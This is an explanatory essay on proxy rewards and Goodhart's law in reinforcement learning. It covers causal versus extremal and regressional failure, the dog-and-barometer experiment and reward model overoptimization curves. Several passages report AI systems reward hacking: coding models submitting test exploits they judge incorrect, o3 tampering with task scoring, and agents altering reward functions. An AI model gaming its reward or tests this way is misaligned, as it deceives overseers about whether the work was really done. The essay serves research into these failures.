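# Rewarding correlates of a goal instead of its constituents, and whether the failure is causal Goodhart

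## Proxy rewards, wrong features and four ways a proxy can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring its behavior. The agent acts, a formula or a second program returns a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The outcome a designer wants is often slow or expensive to measure, and sometimes impossible to measure, so designers commonly score something that tends to occur with it.

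A city wants its residents to reach their destinations without long delays. Roadside sensors can easily measure vehicle speed, and on most days fast traffic and short commutes go together, so an engineer training self-driving cars to relieve congestion may reward speed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies this substitution in a traffic simulation.

Language models are a second example. Their developers want correct answers, but the people who rate the answers cannot always check them, and an authoritative tone makes an answer sound knowledgeable. A model can learn this tone without becoming more accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists an authoritative tone among the easily learned traits that consistently won human approval during training.

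Both rewards score something that usually accompanies the goal, though the designer might have wanted to score something the goal consists of. On one view, such a reward fails because the agent finds a way to raise speed or confidence directly without advancing the goal, which is called causal Goodhart. On other views, the failure comes from noise between the measure and the goal, or from extreme values that nobody had observed when choosing the measure. A further view is that the cause depends on how the feature and the goal are related. A designer who expects trouble only at extreme values will limit how hard the agent optimizes, while one who thinks the reward scores the wrong thing will want to change what it scores.

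### Rewards, policies and features

The true reward, or goal, is the outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training pushes the agent to increase instead. Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Under this definition, a single pair of outcomes in the wrong order makes a reward misspecified, whether or not training on it does any harm.

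A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the policy sets the acceleration of the cars the agent controls, and in a language model, it determines the text the model produces.

A feature is a measurable property of a situation or an output that a reward can score, such as the speed of a car or the number of hedging words in an answer. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth represents a state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Some features, such as one person's well-being, may be valuable in themselves, while others may not be. A proxy can depart from the goal in several ways. It can leave out some of the features that matter. It can include them all but simplify their weights, as when a designer who ought to maximize αx + βy doesn't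 know α and β and maximizes x + y instead. It can also use different features altogether, which is a wrong-feature error. For example, a designer who cares only about x might score y, believing that the two correlate.

### How a feature can be related to a goal

Two quantities can rise and fall together for different reasons. Let V be the goal and U the feature that the proxy scores.

U may be a constituent of V, meaning a part of it, as the price of bread is part of a grocery bill. If bread costs fifty cents more and the shopper buys the same things, the bill goes up by fifty cents, with no causal process in between.

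U may be a cause of V, as watering is a cause of a good tomato harvest. Watering can still fail to produce a good harvest, because sun, soil and insects also affect it. Measurement theorists, who study how observations stand in for things like trust or social status, include this difference between causes and components in their equations. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) writes a composite as an exact weighted sum of its components, while the equation for a variable with observed causes includes an extra term for all unlisted causes.

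U may instead be an effect of V. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer, but the reading doesn't affect the fever. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* applies the same contrast to health questionnaires, comparing a model in which the answers jointly and deterministically form the thing measured with one in which that thing already exists and the answers reflect it probabilistically.

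Finally, U and V may be correlated because they share a cause. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but neither causes the other, since low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain what makes a correlation spurious.

The size of a correlation does not show whether a feature is a component of a concept or one of its effects. Kruasom points out that indicators can correlate because they share wording or a method of measurement, and that the genuine components of something may hardly correlate. A better test is to consider the concept without the feature. Removing an effect makes the concept harder to measure but leaves its meaning roughly the same, while the loss of a component may turn it into a different concept.

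Confident wording is fairly clearly a correlate of correctness rather than a constituent of it. People who know an answer tend to state it firmly and get it right, so knowledge causes both the confidence and the correctness. But this classification depends on what the designer wants. If the goal were answers whose expressed confidence matches their chance of being right, the wording would be a constituent of the goal.

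Speed is a harder case because average speed determines travel time for one car on a fixed route, but not for a group of cars. Suppose two cars each drive ten kilometers. If both drive at 50 kilometers an hour, they each take 12 minutes. If one drives at 90 and the other at 20, their mean speed rises to 55, but their mean travel time also rises, to a little over 18 minutes. The average speed of all cars is therefore a different feature from the average commute, although the difference is hard to see while every car moves at a similar speed.

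### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards by how they differ from the true one, and illustrate each type with traffic:

- Misweighting: the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata but give them different importance, as when a reward for short commutes and gentle acceleration counts acceleration too little and so under-penalizes carbon emissions.
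- Ontological misspecification: the proxy and the true reward use different desiderata to capture the same concept, as when one measures congestion by commute time and the other by vehicle speed.
- Scope: the proxy measures the desiderata over a limited area or period, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

The ontological type includes more than wrong-feature errors like the one in the traffic example. Pan and colleagues put four of their nine proxy rewards in this type. One replaces commute time with velocity, and another replaces the cost of a diabetes treatment with the patient's health risk. A third, for an agent that sets social-distancing rules in an epidemic, leaves out political cost, and a fourth adds a penalty for shooting in a video game.

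Everything the epidemic reward scores is part of the goal, but it omits political cost. One could even describe this as a misweighting that gives political cost a weight of zero. Scoring a wrong feature is therefore only one of several kinds of ontological misspecification, and a finding about ontological misspecification in general need not hold for rewards that score a correlate.

### The four Goodhart categories

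These types describe what is wrong with a reward as written, but not what goes wrong when somebody optimizes it. The usual vocabulary for the latter comes from Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law lumps together at least four mechanisms. He writes U for the proxy and V for the goal, and illustrates all four mechanisms with height and basketball.

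- Regressional Goodhart: if U equals V plus noise, choosing a high U also chooses favorable noise, so V will predictably be lower than U. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.
- Extremal Goodhart: situations in which U is extreme may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people observed the link between U and V. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.
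- Causal Goodhart: if V causes U, or a third thing causes both, then raising U by a route that does not involve V will fail to raise V. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practicing.
- Adversarial Goodhart: optimizing U gives agents with other aims a reason to make high U coincide with what they want. Aspiring professional players may simply lie about their height.

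The causal example is easy to misread because height is the goal in it, whereas in the other three examples height is the proxy and ability is the goal. Here the person wants to be taller, so height is V and basketball skill is U. Practice improves the skill but doesn't make the person taller.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) kept the four categories, subdivided the causal one by which variable someone acts on, and noted that the failures often occur together. The scheme is still used, for instance in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), but other divisions are possible. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz sorts failures by whether the optimizer has misunderstood which variables affect which, the form of the dependence, or its random component.

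### Selection and intervention

The difference between selecting and intervening sets the causal category apart. Selecting means choosing among cases that already exist without changing how they came about. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as keeping only the states in which the proxy is at least some threshold c. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes.

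An editor has a stack of answers from many writers. If she picks out the confidently worded ones, and knowledge produces both confidence and correctness, a larger share of her selection will be correct than of the whole stack. If she instead deletes "perhaps" and "I think" from every answer, the whole stack will sound confident, but the number of correct answers won't change.

Probability theory has separate expressions for observing a variable and setting it. P(V | U = u) is the probability of each value of V given an observation that U equals u. P(V | do(U = u)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, is the probability of each value of V when someone sets U to u. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, setting U erases every arrow that points into U. An observed value of U is therefore evidence about U's causes and their other effects, but an imposed value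 is not. When U and V share a cause and U does not affect V, P(V | U = u) differs from P(V), but P(V | do(U = u)) equals P(V). When U causes V and nothing else connects them, the two expressions are equal, so observations of U and V are enough to predict how setting U will affect V.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days, but doesn't know which. On those days she eats a banana with probability .9 and gets a migraine with probability .9. On other days each probability is .1. If an observer sees her eat a banana, she probably has the deficiency (.18 out of .26, or about .69), and the chance of a migraine is about .65. On days without a banana it is about .12. Now suppose she decides whether to eat a banana regardless of what her body would have led her to do. Her choice then carries no information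 about potassium, and the chance of a migraine is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26 whether or not she eats one.

Not every deliberate change counts as an intervention in this strict sense, and some fall between pure selection and a fully imposed value. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle by hand to match, the needle still predicts storms because its position still depends on the pressure. Soft interventions influence a variable but leave its usual causes in place. Regular cash payments to people on parole, for example, raise their incomes, but those incomes still depend on jobs, savings and family help.

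Regressional and extremal Goodhart both appear in P(V | U = u). In regressional Goodhart, V tends to fall short of U, and in extremal Goodhart, the pattern at ordinary values of U does not continue to extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore hold that selection alone can produce both. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and occurs when someone relies on P(V | U = u) where P(V | do(U = u)) is needed. An adversary can exploit any of these failures. Garrabrant therefore tests for causal Goodhart by finding a case where U is high without anyone having made it so. If the failure disappears in that case, it was causal.

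## The view that wrong features fail because the agent acts on them

A language model rewarded for confident wording could earn more reward by learning more facts, but leaving out "perhaps" is much easier. According to the causal view, agents generally raise a rewarded correlate in the easiest way available, which may not advance the goal.

### The cheapest route to a high score

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the argument a formal shape. They study people rather than trained agents, and their running example is a software company whose screening program counts job applicants' open-source contributions. An applicant with features x can take an action a, which changes the features to x + a at a cost c(a; x). If the program scores applicants by a rule f, a rational applicant picks the action that maximizes

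f(x + a) − c(a; x).

This expression does not include the engineering skill that the company wants. Whether that skill rises depends on whether contributing to open-source projects makes people better engineers. If it does, applicants who contribute more will also become more skilled, which Miller and colleagues call improvement. If skilled people simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions raise the score without raising skill, which they call gaming. The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

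*Agent Incentives* (2021) makes a similar point about artificial agents with a theorem about causal diagrams. The diagram contains the agent's decision, its reward and the other variables in its situation. It allows an incentive to control some variable X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. When the reward scores confident wording, such a chain runs from the choice of words through the wording to the reward, and it need not include correctness. The theorem shows only that the incentive is possible, because whether a particular agent has it depends on quantities that the diagram doesn't specify.

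The case is stronger when the agent's effort is limited. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts an economic model of employment by Holmström and Milgrom, and proves that an optimized agent with finite resources will put too little effort into any dimension of quality that its evaluation does not cover. The proof holds for any training method, provided that quality has many dimensions, evaluation is finite and optimization works. If a reward scores only a correlate, the goal itself is one of the uncovered dimensions. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that training shifts a language model toward surface traits such as length because they take less effort to produce than better reasoning.

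But the agent's costs can also lead it to improve the goal, even when the score is based purely on an effect of the goal. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the goal Y, Y causes Z, and the score depends only on Z. The agent can change X and Z directly at a cost of ½aᵀCa, where a is the vector of changes and C is a matrix whose entry C₁₂ is negative if raising both together saves effort. They show that the goal then changes by exactly −C₁₂.

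For example, let C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. Raising Z by 1 on its own costs 0.625. Also raising X by 0.5 reduces the total cost to 0.5, so the agent does both, and the goal rises by 0.5. If C₁₂ is +0.5 instead, the lowest-cost plan lowers X by 0.5, and the goal falls by 0.5. Exam marks, similarly, are an effect of knowledge, but if cheating is hard enough, studying is the easiest way to get them.

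So a reward for the wrong feature doesn't have to fail. The causal view assumes that the agent can change the feature without changing the goal, and that this is easier than changing the feature by achieving the goal. Only the first premise is about causal structure. Both are very plausible when the rewarded feature is confident wording.

### Where the intervention happens

Manheim and Garrabrant sort causal failures by the variable that somebody sets. They call this somebody the regulator and the proxy the metric, and they distinguish three cases:

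- Shared cause intervention: arrows run from a third variable X to the goal and from X to the metric, and the regulator sets X. Suppose two school tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains every student in test-taking changes this shared cause, and the remaining correlation between the two scores comes from other factors and is probably weaker.
- Intermediary intervention: an arrow runs from the goal to X and another from X to the metric, and the regulator sets X. The metric may rise, but it no longer depends on the goal. If understanding determines the quality of a student's essay and the essay determines the grade, hiring somebody to write the essay is an intervention of this kind.
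- Metric manipulation: the regulator sets the metric itself and touches nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades. How the goal and the metric were connected beforehand makes no difference.

Confident wording correlates with correctness because knowledge causes both. Deleting the hedges from an answer destroys that correlation, but it is metric manipulation because it changes the wording without changing what the model knows. The first case, shared cause intervention, would mean acting on the shared cause, here by giving the model more knowledge. Any developer would be pleased with the result. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an intervention need not make the overall outcome worse and mainly makes the metric less useful for guiding further choices.

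### The dog and the barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ashton tested metric manipulation in a problem small enough to work out by hand. The agent is a dog in Scotland that wants a walk. It cannot observe the air pressure, which determines the coming weather, but it can see a barometer with a button that sets the reading to high. In each period the dog can leave with a coat, leave without one, wait indoors or press the button.

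Pressure is high half the time. The barometer agrees with the pressure 90 percent of the time, and so does the weather in the next period. After a high reading that nobody has tampered with, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, so

P(sun | reading high) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After a press the reading is high whatever the pressure, and it carries no information about the weather:

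P(sun | do(reading high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The dog gets 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, and −8 for wearing the wrong thing in either weather. Every period indoors costs 1, including a period spent pressing the button. Leaving without a coat after a genuine high reading is therefore worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. The interesting choice comes after a low reading. Leaving aside a small discount on later rewards, the options compare as follows:

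| What the dog does when the reading is low | Expected reward from that point | Expected reward over all walks |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a genuine high reading | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Leaves with a coat | 1.84 | 3.48 |
| Presses the button, then leaves without a coat | −1.00 | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, on this problem ten times each. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned a mean reward of 2.05, while A2C learned to wait in all ten and earned 4.15. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN learned to wait in every run and earned 5.39 to A2C's 4.80, so DQN was not simply the weaker learner.

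Ashton's proposed explanation is that DQN learns from batches sampled from a memory of past experiences, and this memory does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine and artificial high readings are pooled. Leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 after a genuine high reading and 0 after an artificial one. If a quarter of the stored high readings came from the button, the pooled average is 3.84. A learner that applies this average to every high reading will value a press at 3.84 − 1 = 2.84, although its true value is −1. The learner will therefore prefer pressing to putting on the coat, which is worth 1.84, and to waiting, which might only bring another low reading.

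A2C learns only from the strategy it is currently following, and Ashton tentatively suggests that this keeps the two kinds of reading apart. Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded and says this might be an artifact of the environment. In a second experiment, where the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75, A2C again found the best strategy in all ten runs. DQN again pressed the button in all ten, and its mean reward was 0.87 against A2C's 3.58. Pressing is even worse in this experiment, because a low reading now predicts low pressure in the next period as well. Ashton also thinks letting the learner observe its own previous actions may solve the problem.

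### Whose causal mistake it is

Ashton's reward correctly scored what the dog wanted, a walk in suitable clothing, but the learner failed because it misjudged what a press would do. When a reward uses the wrong features, the designer has misjudged the causes, though the agent may understand them perfectly.

The same barometer can illustrate both. Suppose the designer wants the dog to walk in good weather, notices that good weather follows high readings, and rewards the dog for high readings. The dog now earns the most reward by pressing the button. It will do so if it knows how the barometer works, but not if it wrongly believes that only air pressure can move the needle. Better causal knowledge would have corrected DQN's error, but here it makes the outcome worse.

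The literature does not always distinguish these two mistakes. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the causal category as "Causal Model Failure", in which an agent acts on a wrong model of causes and its interventions break the structure it was relying on. That describes DQN well, but not a dog that presses the button because pressing is rewarded. Manheim and Garrabrant had used a wider definition, under which causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding, because the regulator's own action can change the relationship. In their example, a regulator relies on a model of wind speed and builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

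A designer who rewards a correlate does not always misread the causes. An engineer may know that speed is only a correlate of short commutes and reward it anyway, because nothing better is easy to measure. The engineer's mistake is expecting the agent to find it hard, or not worthwhile, to raise speed without shortening commutes.

Recent work on programming agents gives some evidence that an agent can pursue a correlate of the goal even when it can tell the two apart. Passing tests is normally an effect of correct code, so rewarding passed tests rewards a correlate of correctness. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on tests with deliberate loopholes and questioned them at intervals. The models first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and only later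 exploited the loopholes frequently. In one example followed through training, the model at first takes an exploit for a correct solution, later doubts it, and finally writes that the exploit does not solve the problem but submits it anyway.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a similar result in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). After tampering with the scoring of a task, OpenAI's o3 model consistently answered that its plan did not match the user's intention, though on some other tasks it reliably thought its exploits were acceptable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In 404 of the 681 runs that its judges classed as reward hacking (59 percent), the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The other 41 percent lacked such evidence, and what an agent writes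 is an imperfect guide to what it has worked out.

The causal view requires only that an easy way to produce the feature exists and that training finds it, so the agent need not understand its task. METR contrasts current models with an older agent that exploited the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played.

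### Whether such errors are easy to avoid

When Garrabrant proposed the causal category in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he doubted that it mattered much for AI. Most of his human examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded silly to him, and he could not think of a good AI example. He thought most AI did not act in settings where the problem could arise, and that an agent in such a setting could easily avoid it by checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy.

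Manheim disagreed in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. Inferring causes is hard even from randomized trials, because a trial rarely covers every combination of circumstances. A government that kills crop-eating birds may discover too late that the birds were also eating insects that damage crops. Manheim attributed the lack of AI examples to human designers, who usually choose a system's available actions with the causes already in mind, and to test environments, which are simple and well specified. He expected such errors to appear once agents could act freely in complicated settings. Ashton's experiment later showed that an off-the-shelf learner can make such an error even in a very simple setting.

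All of this concerns errors the agent makes about its own goal. With a wrong-feature reward, the designer has to check whether the proxy causes the goal, and the agent's skill at causal inference doesn't help. AI examples are also easy to find once the designer's mistakes count. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes one. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward learned from people's preferences may come to favor length. Optimizing that reward can then produce longer answers that are no better.

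Miller and colleagues prove that the designer's version is not easy to avoid in general. Any procedure that can design scoring rules that lead people to improve can also be used, with modest extra computation, to work out which features cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causal structure from data.

However, the theorem concerns a designer who starts without knowing the causes. A designer can tell without a trial that deleting "perhaps" will not make an answer correct. In such cases the error is easy to recognize, as Garrabrant thought, and the hard part is finding something better to score. The difficulty of causal inference matters more for features whose role is unclear, such as open-source contributions in the hiring example.

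### Causal failure or adversarial failure

Another difficulty is that Manheim and Garrabrant, who proposed the scheme, put an agent that games an incentive in a different category. They discuss the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and that people began to breed cobras to collect it. They call this the "normal cobra effect" and classify it as adversarial Goodhart, because the regulator doesn't act directly but offers an incentive to somebody with other aims. Yet they describe the mechanism as a form of causal Goodhart that works by metric manipulation. Breeding is an additional cause of dead cobras that the authorities had not considered, and it raises the count without reducing the number of wild snakes.

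Like the cobra breeder, an agent trained on a wrong-feature reward responds to an incentive somebody else has set, but it has no separate aims. The breeder wanted money for other purposes before anyone offered a reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent's goal after the incentive is its original goal plus the regulator's metric. If an agent starts training with no goal of its own, the sum contains only the metric.

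This failure fits other descriptions of adversarial Goodhart even less well. Manheim describes cases in which one system exploits the way another optimizes. The energy company Enron, for example, could manipulate electricity prices by scheduling maintenance strategically, because it knew how the market's software would respond. A car that drives fast because its designer rewarded speed isn't exploiting anyone else's optimization. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim said that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed further work.

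A failure can be both adversarial and causal, because "adversarial" describes who changed the proxy and what they wanted, while "causal" describes how it changed. The causal label is more useful here for choosing a remedy. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant advises keeping the proxy secret from ordinary adversaries, for instance by not telling employees which metrics their employer uses. Secrecy can't protect a training reward, because training adjusts the agent according to its score even if the agent is never told the scoring rule. His advice for causal failures, to check that the proxy causes the goal, applies directly to choosing a reward.

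### A causal diagnosis of language model training

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the causal view to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method people compare a language model's answers, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and the language model then trains to raise the predicted ratings. Fokoué draws the situation as

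response → surface features → predicted rating ← unobserved aspects of preference → true preference.

The surface features include length, formatting and a confident tone. They accompanied approval in the data, so the reward model learned to rate them highly. Training then leads the language model to write longer, more heavily formatted and more confident answers, without affecting the true preference. On this account the causal misreading is in the reward model, which learned which features tend to accompany people's approval and now rates answers that a language model has shaped to score highly.

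The diagram describes the mechanism clearly, but it has no arrow from the response to the true preference. This means that no change to an answer could ever please people more, so the failure follows from the way the diagram is drawn. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a better diagram, in which a response contains both causal factors, which affect its true quality, and spurious factors such as length. Both kinds affect the predicted reward, but only the path from the spurious factors leads to reward hacking, and the paper proposes a reward model that ignores them. With both paths in the diagram, a language model can raise its score by writing better answers or by padding them. Which it will do can't be determined from the arrows alone, because it depends on which is easier, as in Miller and colleagues' example.

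## The view that wrong features fail through noise or at extreme values

Other researchers think rewards based on the wrong features fail because of noise or extreme values. Some of them use "causal" only for cases where an agent interferes with how the reward is calculated.

### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar took this position in 2019. They compared the four Goodhart categories with the stages at which a designer's wishes can get lost on the way to an agent's behavior. They described the agent's objective at five levels:

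- Ideal: a perfect description of what the designer wants.
- Model: the closest description that the designer's chosen formalism allows, such as the best possible reward function over the states a simulator records.
- Design: the reward that the designer actually writes down.
- Implementation: the code that runs, including the code for the environment.
- Revealed: the objective that an observer would infer from the agent's behavior.

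Each gap between neighboring levels produces a different kind of failure. If no reward in the chosen formalism matches the ideal exactly, maximizing even the best one also selects for the difference between them, which is regressional Goodhart. If the designer specifies a worse reward than the best available one, it may agree with the goal in ordinary situations but diverge from it at the maximum, which is extremal Goodhart. If the running code has flaws, the agent can exploit them to change its reward, and Krakovna and Kumar reserve the term causal Goodhart for this kind of tampering. The last gap, between the code and the agent's behavior, includes robustness failures such as unsafe exploration.

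They draw tampering as U* → U ← W, where U* is the true objective, U is the reward, and W is something else that affects the reward, such as the parameters of the reward function, the feedback people give, or the state of a shutdown button. In one test environment, an agent should carry diamonds to a goal area. If it alters the reward function so that rocks earn reward, its reward goes up without any more diamonds arriving.

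Krakovna and Kumar classify the boat-racing game differently, as extremal Goodhart. The designers wanted the boat to follow the course, but they rewarded it for hitting blocks. Following the course is a local maximum of this reward, meaning that small changes to the boat's behavior lower the score. Going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly scores higher. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal because the reward matched the goal in ordinary racing, and the boat found a kind of behavior that the reward wasn't designed for.

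By the same reasoning, rewarding speed to shorten commutes is a design error, and its failure would be extremal. But the boat also fits the broader definition of causal Goodhart in the previous section. Progress along the course normally causes the boat to hit blocks, but circling produces hits without progress, so circling could take the place of W in the diagram. Krakovna and Kumar classify the failure differently because the circling boat doesn't tamper with the reward function or its inputs. Their disagreement with the causal view is therefore largely about how broadly to define "causal".

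They themselves doubted parts of the mapping. They could not place adversarial Goodhart in it, since an adversary can exploit any of the gaps. They were also unsure that the model level separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poorly chosen formalism can depart from the ideal in systematic ways and so cause extremal failures too. This second doubt affects how wrong features are classified. If a traffic simulator records speeds but not journeys, speed may be the best reward anyone can write in it. The mapping would then make the same reward a regressional problem, so the reward's category would depend on what else the designer could have written.

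### An experiment with a gold reward model

Krakovna and Kumar's argument is conceptual. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers to measure the true reward in detail would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and defined the true reward as its score.

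Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used both best-of-n, which only picks among answers the model has already generated, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model.

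For both methods they measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from the starting one. For best-of-n it has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, with a natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The results formed simple curves when plotted against d = √KL:

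best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes the initial climb, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downward. Each method has its own α and β, which also vary with the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a KL of 6.25 and lose all its gains by a KL of 25. The proxy score kept rising throughout.

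Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using only values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined less under optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

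These smooth curves are averages over many questions. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model is also rather inaccurate on riddles. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it omits the further gap between the gold labels and what people want.

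### Later versions of the experiment

Several groups have since found similar curves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and reported that the gold score fell under both methods, but in the best-of-n runs the fall was hard to see until the experimenters added noise to 25 percent of the training labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and also found that gold scores rose and then fell.

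Khalaf and colleagues also built an extremal failure. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the answers the proxy scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and then collapsed. An error confined to the top of the scale is therefore enough to produce this rise and collapse, though other kinds of error might also produce it.

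The pattern also appears outside language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimizing an imperfect proxy past some point often lowers the true reward, across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent version in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data.

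They explain it with a simple model in which the gold scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the probability that a given answer suits a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When K is small, the limit grows with √K, like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes the logarithmic term, only more data can raise the limit. The model contains no wrong feature and no extreme region where the proxy is misleading, so lack of information is enough to stop the gains. But it does not by itself explain why the gold score falls.

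### Why ordinary noise cannot make the goal fall

Gao and colleagues used the Goodhart categories to interpret their two coefficients. They began with the regressional case, in which the proxy X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Suppose that X and Z are both normally distributed with mean zero. To predict X from X̂, look for a number k that makes the remainder X − kX̂ uncorrelated with X̂. The noise is independent of X, so the covariance of X and X̂ is just Var(X), and the variance of X̂ is Var(X) + Var(Z). The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with X̂ when

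Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0, or k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

For variables that are jointly normal, being uncorrelated means being independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the proxy score is. The expected gold score is then k times the proxy score. If the means are not zero, the same argument gives

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction k is the average gain in the gold score for each point gained on the proxy. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, k is 0.8, and an answer that scores 10 points higher on the proxy has a gold score 8 points higher on average. If the noise has four times the gold score's variance, k is 0.2, and the average gain is only 2 points. Because k is always positive, drawing more answers raises the expected gold score along with the highest proxy score, however slowly. Gao and colleagues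 prove that nearly the same formula holds for any noise that stays within narrow enough bounds.

Since their gold scores did fall, they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was at work. They expected the main cause to be extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. On this interpretation, β mostly reflects extremal failure, and it is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust. The regressional part appears in α, as the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the initial slope of the gold score. They set adversarial Goodhart aside because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

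This is an argument by elimination, and its last step is weaker for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. The comparisons used to train the proxy contained answers from the starting language model, and best-of-n draws its candidates from that same kind of model. The winning answers are rare but don't come from a new distribution, so "extreme" here can only mean that the proxy was trained on few answers like them.

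### Answer length as two kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues illustrate causal Goodhart with the answer-length example from the previous section, in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better. They also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. In that version, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to always score longer answers higher, but beyond some length, longer answers stop being better.

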